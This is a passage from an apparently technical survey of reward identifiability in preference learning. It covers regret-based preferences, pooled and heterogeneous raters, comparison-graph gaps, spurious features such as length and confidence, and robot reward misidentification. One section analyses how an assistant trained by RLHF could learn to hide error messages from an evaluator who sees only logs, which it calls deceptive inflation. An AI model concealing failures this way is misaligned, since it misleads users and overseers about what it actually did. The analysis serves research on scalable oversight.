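Knox and colleagues use a weaker definition of identifiability, which doesn't require recovering the reward function itself. They assume unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of some fixed length, with choices that follow a given preference model. That model is identifiable if the reward function and discount factor that best fit the choices always have the same set of optimal policies as the true ones, whatever the clip length and environment.

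The regret model provably meets this definition. The clips with zero regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions, and they rank highest, so the comparisons show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof requires only that people prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and choose evenly between clips with equal regret. It therefore does not depend on the logistic formula, and it holds even if people never make mistakes.

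The model in which people add up rewards can fail when choices are error-free or runs differ in length, as already described. It can also fail when each clip is a single step, because such clips give no information about the discount factor. Judging by regret avoids the problem with error-free choices. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky action either loses 10 points or wins, with equal chance. Someone who compares outcomes ranks the clips in the same order whether winning is worth 11 or 9. Someone who compares regret prefers both risky clips, even the one that loses, to the safe clip if winning is worth 11, but prefers the safe clip to both if winning is worth 9.

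The theorem helps only if people choose this way. Knox and colleagues collected preferences about a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The regret model predicted those preferences better than total reward did and led to policies that served the workers' intended task better. This is good evidence for the regret model on a task that the workers understood. But the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they prefer a good decision with bad luck to a bad decision with good luck.

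The choice between these models matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, have predictable results and end the run. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also be wrong about what the system did. An AI agent may do much of its work in the background, so that the user sees only a log or a closing message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation o and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of states s produced it. The evaluator then compares expected returns under this belief:

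P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(Ḡ(o) − Ḡ(o′))), where Ḡ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over the possible sequences s.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user discovers the problem later. When the log is clean, the evaluator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so a clean log is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 to the evaluator.

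Standard RLHF does not model this belief, so it learns a return of 7 for every run that ends with a clean log. An assistant that cannot complete the installation would then hide the error, because hiding it scores 7 and showing it scores 0. More comparisons from the same evaluator would only confirm these scores.

Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policies that look best to the evaluator. When such a policy is not truly optimal, it has at least one of two faults, both measured against an optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's performance more, as when the assistant hides an error. In overjustification, the policy lowers true performance to correct an underestimate, for example by filling the output with detailed logs to prove that the assistant did the work.

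#### What remains ambiguous when the belief is known

Even if the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes and build this into the learning algorithm, the comparisons show only that a clean log is worth 7 more than a visible error. Returns of 10 for success and −5 for a hidden failure fit, but so do returns of 8 and 3, because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 is also 7. Hiding an error is worse than showing it if the return is −5 but better if it is 3, so the comparisons don't determine whether the reward function favors honesty about errors.

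In general, a change to the returns has no effect on the comparisons if its average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback determines the return function up to a constant and the set of such changes, which they call the ambiguity. In some environments, the ambiguity contains reward functions that would lead to arbitrarily bad policies.

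In other cases the ambiguity disappears. Suppose the assistant sometimes produces a garbled log, after which the evaluator thinks success and a hidden failure equally likely. If the log has no value of its own, the evaluator's expected return after seeing it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This gives a second equation for the two unknown returns, and only 10 and −5 satisfy both equations.

This calculation requires the evaluator's beliefs as an input, but in practice developers don't have the evaluator's probabilities for every log. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), therefore models these beliefs. The belief model can also be wrong. If the evaluator in the example were more trusting than the developers assumed, the learner would incorrectly attribute some of that trust to the evaluator valuing success more or minding hidden failures less.

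Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the system's exact policy and the environment's dynamics and reasons perfectly. This evaluator would give correct feedback on average, even without observing anything, because they could work out how well the policy performs. They would know, for instance, that the assistant hides its errors, so they would trust a clean log less. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

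### Treating many people as one

Most preference datasets combine the choices of many people and train the reward model without identifying who made each choice. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B by one point, and the other 40 per cent prefer B by ten points. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A receives 60 per cent of the votes. This result fits equally well with a Bradley–Terry model in which everyone prefers A by about 0.4 points and sometimes picks B by mistake. But the average preference for A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points, which strongly favours B.

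*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who depend on it.

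Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic algorithm that learns from comparisons alone will, for some populations, produce scores that rank the alternatives differently from their average value, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about anonymous preferences and extends the analysis to DPO.

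#### The Borda count

Instead, the Bradley–Terry model learns scores that rank the alternatives by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An alternative's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking holds if the pairs are drawn uniformly and the model can give each alternative any score.

This can make the ranking of two answers depend on a third. Suppose that 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest. If the dataset had contained only A and B, the model would have scored A highest, even with everyone's preferences unchanged.

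Voters can also exploit the rule. If the people who like A best falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

With pooled data, the learned order matches the order of average values if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every alternative, under mild further conditions. The two orders can differ when people disagree much more about some answers than others, as they do about the Pell Grant. The Borda count then tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences, a concern *The Sign Estimator* also raises. But giving those preferences full weight risks letting a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

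The Borda result depends on how the developers choose the pairs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a language model to predict the probabilities of twelve possible outcomes when a simulated robot pushes a cube. A judge then picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to the real one, which the model did not see. Most of the outcomes compared came from the model's own predictions rather than a uniform draw, and the order that Bradley–Terry training targets differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

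Shi and colleagues' experiment also separates the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the assumption about how the judge chooses. Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given condition. Such an outcome can still win a comparison by being closer to the real result than its rival. When they trained on the same comparisons with a formula that included the judge's actual rule, at most 1.4 percentage points ended up on such outcomes. The comparisons contained the right information, but Bradley–Terry training relied on a wrong assumption about how the judge chose.

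#### Hidden instructions in a real dataset

Hidden context can come from the raters' instructions as well as from the raters themselves. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, without labeling the combined data by instruction. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

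The model trained on helpfulness did so for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7 per cent, and the combined model for 25.1 per cent. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying which answers were helpful. Its accuracy was 49.5 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the combined model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. Scores varied more within these ranges for the combined data than for either part, which can serve as a sign of missing information. Using a score near the bottom of the range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4 per cent for one version of the method and 20.3 per cent for another, with helpfulness accuracy a little over 66 per cent for both. This makes the system cautious where raters seem to disagree, but it does not recover an answer's average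 value, which their theorem shows is impossible in general.

### Can the data reveal that there are different groups?

An even split between two answers can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes look the same whether everyone chooses at random or half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B. The votes would also look the same if nobody had a preference and the interface forced them to pick an answer. These cases call for different responses, such as averaging out the noise, personalising the system or asking a better question. Asking each person the same question twice would separate random choice from lasting disagreement, because people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time and people with firm preferences never do.

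Comparing many answers does not necessarily help if each person makes only one comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that everyone scores answers by a weighted sum of the same features, such as relevance and style, but with personal weights. If half the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w, every comparison splits evenly. This is true for any w, so we cannot learn from the votes what the two groups care about.

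The problem also arises when the groups differ in size. Suppose that 60 per cent of people have the weights w and 40 per cent have −w. For a pair in which the larger group prefers A by two points, A receives 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119, or about 57.6 per cent of the votes. If instead 20 per cent have the weights w and the rest are indifferent, A receives 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also about 57.6 per cent. The two populations agree on every other pair as well, because equal numbers of people with opposite weights split their votes evenly between the two options, as indifferent people do.

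Asking each person to pick a favourite from three answers breaks this symmetry. Suppose half the people score the answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, the first and third answers each get about 44 per cent of the votes and the middle one gets about 12 per cent, whereas indifferent people would give each answer a third.

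Such three-way choices can determine the entire distribution of personal weights, even with one choice per person. The answers must vary enough, the answers people see must not depend on their weights, and very large weights must be sufficiently rare. This theorem comes from economics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012 in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, a paper about inferring a population's tastes from individual choices. Chidambaram and colleagues later brought it to preference learning.

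The negative result for pairs rules out a method that works for every possible population, but pairs can still reveal groups in some populations. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, comparisons almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so scores picked at random would have zero probability of falling in it.

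This is plausible because there are more vote shares than unknowns. Five answers form ten pairs, which give ten vote shares, and there are only nine unknowns: four score differences for each of the two groups and the size of one group. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example in which a model with two components recovers the preferences of two annotators without knowing who made each choice.

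The exceptions include groups with exactly opposite weights. Real groups will rarely be exact opposites, but a population of near-opposite groups produces vote shares only slightly different from those of other populations, so telling the two apart could take an enormous number of comparisons. The positive result also assumes we know that there are two groups of choosers.

### How wrong can the assumed model be?

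A learner with a wrong model of how people choose can still infer a harmless reward function. Skalse and Abate work out which departures from the standard models are safe in inverse reinforcement learning. They assume the learner fits the wrong model perfectly to unlimited data, and call the model robust to the error if the learned reward function is always equivalent to the true one for the intended purpose.

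A common model of demonstrations is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected return. A learner that uses this model and needs only an optimal policy can find one if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, whatever their exact frequencies. This works because the learner infers a reward function under which the most frequent actions are optimal. The person who wants to save but usually overspends doesn't meet this condition, and the learner would conclude that they want to spend.

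If the learner needs the correct ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only errors in the noise level. In the Bradley–Terry model, such an error also only multiplies the reward function by a positive number. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it affects language-model training that penalizes drift from the original model. Doubling the rewards changes the best policy in the same way as halving the penalty's strength.

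Errors about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics are more dangerous, and none of the standard models is robust to them. In the earlier example of a robot with two routes, a user with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers the direct route, worth 5, to the longer one, which has a return of 4 over two steps. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.51 could fit the user's behaviour perfectly with rewards of 106 and −200 for the two steps, since 106 − 0.51 × 200 = 4. But at the user's discount factor, the longer route would have a return of 106 − 0.5 × 200 = 6, so the learned reward function would favour the wrong route.

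The error of 0.01 has a large effect because the two rewards are huge and nearly cancel, which can happen after potential shaping. Rewards of 1 and about 5.88 fit the same behaviour under the same wrong assumption, but with them the direct route is still better at a discount factor of 0.5. The harm from the error therefore depends on which of the fitting reward functions the learner returns.

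## How do gaps in a finite set of comparisons leave the reward undecided?

A real preference dataset contains only a small fraction of the pairs people could have compared. Collecting more labels for the same pairs does not provide the information that the missing pairs would have added. How much of the reward stays undecided depends on how the compared pairs connect through shared items and on how the two items in each pair differ.

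### Groups that no comparison links

Suppose each answer has its own score, estimated separately from the others. We can draw the data as a comparison graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that someone has compared. Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model determines the scores, up to one shared constant, if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every pair of answers.

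A thousand people compare two answers to a question, A and B, and another thousand compare two other answers to it, C and D. Each time 73 per cent prefer the first, so A is one point above B, and C is one point above D. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these choices, but so do 1, 0, 6 and 5, or 1, 0, −4 and −5. Another million votes on the same two pairs would not show whether A or C is the best answer, but a few hundred votes between B and C probably would.

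If we pick pairs to compare at random, the comparisons usually link all n items into a connected graph once the chance of including each pair exceeds (log n)/n. For 1,000 items, that is about 0.7 per cent of the 499,500 possible pairs, or roughly 3,450 comparisons.

But a connected graph can still give poor estimates. For example, people might compare eleven answers in a chain, each only with its neighbours. If each of the ten estimated differences in reward has a typical error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the estimated difference between the two ends has a typical error of 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63.

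The estimates can also fail to be finite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that finite estimates exist only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other. In the simplest case, this condition fails because one item wins all its comparisons. Adding a penalty for large scores makes the estimates finite, but the size of the item's lead then depends partly on the penalty.

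Preference datasets for language models often have just two answers to each prompt, and raters rarely compare answers across prompts. The graph linking compared answers is then a collection of isolated pairs. If a reward model learned a separate score for each answer, these comparisons would give it no information about new answers. It can score new answers only because it scores all answers through the same features, so how far the comparisons determine the reward depends on which features they cover.

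### Directions that no comparison covers

For a linear reward, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), the predicted choice between y and y′ depends only on

w · d, where d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

For any vector v with v · d = 0 for every compared pair, w and w + v give the same predictions for those pairs, so no labels for them can distinguish the two. The data constrain w only along the directions that the differences d span.

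The feature differences from a thousand comparisons can span at most a thousand directions. If the reward were linear in LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, and those features were held fixed, at least 3,096 directions would remain free. To determine every weight, the differences must span the whole feature space, which is the rank condition for linear rewards. A free direction matters only if the answers we later compare differ along it.

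#### Correctness and length

In the earlier example of accuracy and length, let the first feature be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Every training pair compares a long correct answer with a short wrong one, so the feature difference is always (1, 1) and the score gap is always w₁ + w₂. If 88 per cent of people choose the long correct answer, the best fit has w₁ + w₂ = 2, and every pair of weights with that sum fits equally well.

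| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Predicted share choosing the long correct answer over the short wrong one | Predicted share choosing a short correct answer over a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A chatbot trained on the second reward function would give a short correct answer, while one trained on the fourth would give a long wrong one.

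A training algorithm still returns particular weights, but the units in which we measure length can determine which answer those weights favour. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move along (1, 1), so it ends at the third row, which gives a short correct answer and a long wrong one the same reward. If we measured length in smaller units, so that a long answer counted as 3, the difference would be (1, 3) and the same algorithm would end at weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The resulting reward function would predict that only 17 per cent of people choose the short correct answer over the long wrong one.

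#### A few informative pairs

In real data the correlation is rarely perfect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training pairs compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and people care only about correctness. The rank condition now holds, so unlimited data of this kind would give the right weights. But with 1,000 pairs, the typical error is about 0.1 in w₁ + w₂ and about 1 in w₁ − w₂, which depends on only those 10 pairs.

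Learning the wrong reward function would barely change held-out accuracy. The reward function that counts only correctness predicts 88 per cent of choices, and the one that counts only length predicts a little over 87 per cent.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

These examples assume that some setting of the weights predicts people's choices exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop that assumption in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* and prove that the usual loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only when they are the same. The average is over the compared pairs, with more frequent pairs counting for more.

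With enough data, fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's choices on the pairs in the dataset. The result can depend heavily on which pairs those are. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives all three answers the same score. If it contains only the first two pairs, the model fits them perfectly and predicts that about 84 per cent of people prefer A to C. The true figure is 30 per cent, but this error can't be detected from the fit.

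Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem with simulated choices that break the Bradley–Terry rule. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to the closest Bradley–Terry scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In a matching simulation where choices followed the rule, the average probability error fell to 2.8 points.

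They also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry fit. For each prompt, the developer draws the winner from one source and the loser independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. This is convenient for a developer who pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, but the reward model would learn any difference in how often the two models produce an answer. If the strong model were four times as likely to use a bulleted list, and the answers differed in nothing else, an answer with a list would score log 4, or about 1.4, whether or not people prefer lists.

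#### Margin and connectivity

How many comparisons are enough depends on the margin, which is the true score gap between two answers, and on the learned reward function's error in estimating that gap. The function ranks a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the margin, so it can make large errors on pairs with large margins and still rank them correctly.

The other quantity generalises the connectedness of the comparison graph. Take any two reward functions f and g in the model class, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair. Connectivity is

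λ = the smallest possible value of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs).

A small λ means that at least two reward functions nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs. In the correctness-and-length example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) agree on all the training pairs, so λ is zero if the test set includes short correct answers against long wrong ones. If such pairs instead make up 1 per cent of the training set and half of the test set, λ is 0.02. For separate scores, λ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences, and is zero when the rank condition fails in a direction that the test pairs cover.

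If the true reward function is in the model class, Pukdee and colleagues prove that with high probability, for any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and C grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. When λ is zero, the bound guarantees nothing for any number of comparisons.

To see whether this matters outside simulations, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on the fixed features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of those datasets, with labels from a strong reward model.

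| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety and cover the test pairs poorly, and they did worse than SHP despite larger margins. UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but less connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. One would expect this from a worst-case measure, since the true reward function may not be one of the two that are hard to tell apart.

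Connectivity also depends on the model class. Because λ is a minimum over pairs of reward functions, adding functions to the class can lower it but never raise it. By this measure, training a richer model on the same comparisons leaves the reward at least as undecided.

### Three robots with accurate reward models

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides strong evidence of this problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

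Each task came with a true reward function, which Tien and colleagues used to label the comparisons and then hid from the learner. To get a range of good and bad behaviour, they replaced some of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They produced 324 trajectories this way and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward function, then trained a policy on the learned rewards for a million steps.

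| Task | Accuracy on unseen test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the bad policy earned a return of 45.0 under the learned reward function, and the good policy earned 3.4. These scores rule out a failure of reinforcement learning as the explanation, because the training algorithm had found the policy that the learned reward function scored higher.

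Every trajectory was compared with every other, so the comparison graph was fully connected, but the data lacked variety in the states that the trajectories visited.

The feeding task shows this most clearly. In nearly all the trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Both rewards rank a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth above one 10 centimetres in front. But a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth ranks below both of those positions under the true reward, and above a spoon touching the mouth under the learned one. The policy pushed the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

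In Reacher, high reward was slightly correlated with fast-moving joints in the training data. The correlation was too weak to matter among the test trajectories, but the policy could spin the joints much faster than in any trajectory in the data, so the reward model's small weight on speed came to outweigh everything else. Held-out comparisons cannot reveal this problem, because their trajectories have the same narrow range of speeds.

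More comparisons of the same kind had mixed effects. The success rate for feeding was 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons, 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with 52,326. In Reacher, accuracy on test pairs rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent between the smallest and the largest dataset, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In a fourth task, where a simulated animal mainly has to run forwards, the learned reward function no longer clearly rated the bad policy higher when trained on the two larger datasets. This may be because the true reward depends almost entirely on one feature that the network received directly as input.

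#### Irrelevant features, missing features and noise

Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This greatly improved performance on Reacher, which fell almost in proportion to the number of such inputs they left in. Performance on Feeding did not improve, because the network needs the misleading signed difference to compute the distance.

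When the reward network could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and its success rate dropped from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so only the reward network needed to observe the food.

Noisy labels also made the resulting policies far worse, even when one simulated judge, which followed the Bradley–Terry formula, mislabelled just under 3 per cent of the pairs. Accuracy on test pairs stayed at least as high as with perfect labels. In some cases a reward model with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5 per cent.

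This does not contradict the theorem that noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones, because the theorem relies on knowing how often people choose each side of a pair, and here each pair had only one label. When one side of a pair is strongly favored, a single wrong label is just misleading data. Noise helps only when the dataset is very large, and 52,326 comparisons of 324 trajectories were apparently too few.

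#### Larger reward networks

Larger networks did not consistently perform better, as they should have if the failures came from a lack of capacity. The standard network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and Tien and colleagues tried wider and deeper ones, tuning the training settings for each size. Performance improved steadily with size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, it improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks tended to do worse.

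They also measured the EPIC distance between the learned reward functions and the true one, which potential shaping and positive scaling do not change. On the states in the comparison data, a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the truth than the standard network (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that the trained policies visited, it was farther away (0.707 against 0.598). The larger network used its extra capacity to match the comparisons, which did not determine the rewards in those other states.

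Itch scratching is harder to classify. A proper scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force. The network's inputs contained all this information, but neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Performance improved drastically once Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened. So the network needed a better representation, which extra units did not supply.

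These networks were tiny by current standards and learned from scratch. A language model that is trained into a reward model already has features for many things people care about, so the capacity results may not apply to it. The signed-distance error is more general, since both rules fit the comparisons for any network that can represent both.

### Spurious features in language reward models

Language data contain correlations of the same kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those raters chose, and reward models have tended to favour length since RLHF was first used for text. Some of this is not a gap in the data. If raters really do choose longer or more flattering answers, a reward model that favours them has learned the raters' choices correctly.

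*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates the two by comparing models' preferences with people's. It covers length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences, so the models' preferences did not simply match those of people.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) illustrates this ambiguity with a synthetic task. A model has to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in the training examples four of the five belong to the same category throughout, such as fruit. If that category is fruit, rewarding anything that is not a fruit fits these examples perfectly. On sets built around other categories, the standard reward model often did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, probably because it had learned that kind of rule.

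*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had three generated answers: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier correct one (477 words). An older model chose at chance between the wrong answer and the shorter correct one, but usually preferred the wordier correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. In the terms of the earlier table, the developers had made the weight on length negative.

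Correcting a bias toward one feature can also shift the bias to another. If correctness, length and a confident tone all rise together, the comparisons determine only the sum of their three weights, so when the weight on length is forced to zero, the weight on confidence can rise to compensate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies confidence and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, as the most likely substitutes for length. Fein and colleagues found a strong preference for confidence in all five of their models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

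*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training sets with weak and strong spurious correlations and found that models "often but not always" did worse with the strong ones.

#### When the random seed decides

If several reward functions fit equally well, chance can determine which one a training run returns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. But the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. On a version with lava, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute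 most of the differences in performance to how often the learned reward function followed the spurious feature.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models for language models with the same data and settings, and the scores for the same response varied widely. Part of that variation may just reflect the free constant for each prompt, so the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt would be a better test.

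A model can also make the correct choice for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Typically 20 to 30 per cent of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, whereas correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly by accident. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model judged each critique by its similarity to a human one, so it could count a valid point that the human left out as a flaw.

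#### More data from the same source

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited data. They analyse DPO for models whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine people's preferences while others are spurious. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, describes two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or differences in it between the two answers may correlate with differences in the features that determine preferences. Both patterns come from the source of the data, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove them.

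A post about the first paper, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, reports a test in which the spurious correlations reversed after training. A neural network's accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

By the rank condition, unlimited data give the spurious features a weight of exactly zero if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward depends only on the relevant features, and the comparisons cover every direction. Reliance on the spurious features can therefore persist only if at least one of these conditions fails.

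Comparisons can leave the reward undecided when the relevant features capture only part of what people value. In a hotel-recommendation task from *Selective Tie Learning*, a hotel's value depends on its price, distance and star rating, plus a random term fixed for each hotel. Other details, such as the age of the building, correlate with the hotel's value. If those details carry information about the random term, a model that predicts choices as well as possible will use them, however many comparisons it is trained on. Using them improves its predictions until the correlation changes.

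## What can a larger model change in principle?

Training a larger network on the same comparisons does not rule out any reward function that already fits them perfectly. Let F be the set of reward functions that a small model can represent, and suppose that a larger model's set, G, contains all of F. Let D be the set of all reward functions that predict the exact choice probability for every pair people compared, whether or not any model can represent them. The small model's perfect fits are the functions in both F and D, and the large model's are the functions in both G and D. Because everything in F is also in G,

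F ∩ D ⊆ G ∩ D.

Adding capacity never shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the preference data perfectly. At best, it adds the true reward function to a set that lacked it. If the smaller class already contained the true function, a larger class can only add other functions that fit equally well.

### Correct and polite answers

Suppose a chatbot's answer is either correct (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and either polite (p = 1) or not (p = 0). People want answers that are both correct and polite, so the true reward is 2 for those answers and 0 for all others. The small class contains the reward functions ac + bp, where a and b are learned weights. The large class adds a product term, giving ac + bp + m·cp. The true reward function has a = b = 0 and m = 2, so it is in the large class but not the small one.

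If unlimited numbers of people compare each of the six pairs of answer types equally often and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the large class recovers the true reward function up to a constant. The small class can't fit their choices perfectly, because matching the choices between the best answer and the half-good ones requires weights of 2, while matching those among the other three answers requires weights of 0. Its best fit is a = b ≈ 0.87.

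| Comparison | True share choosing the first | Small class's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite, against only one of the two | 88% | 70.5% |
| Correct and polite, against neither | 88% | 85% |
| Only correct, against only polite | 50% | 50% |
| Only one of the two, against neither | 50% | 70.5% |

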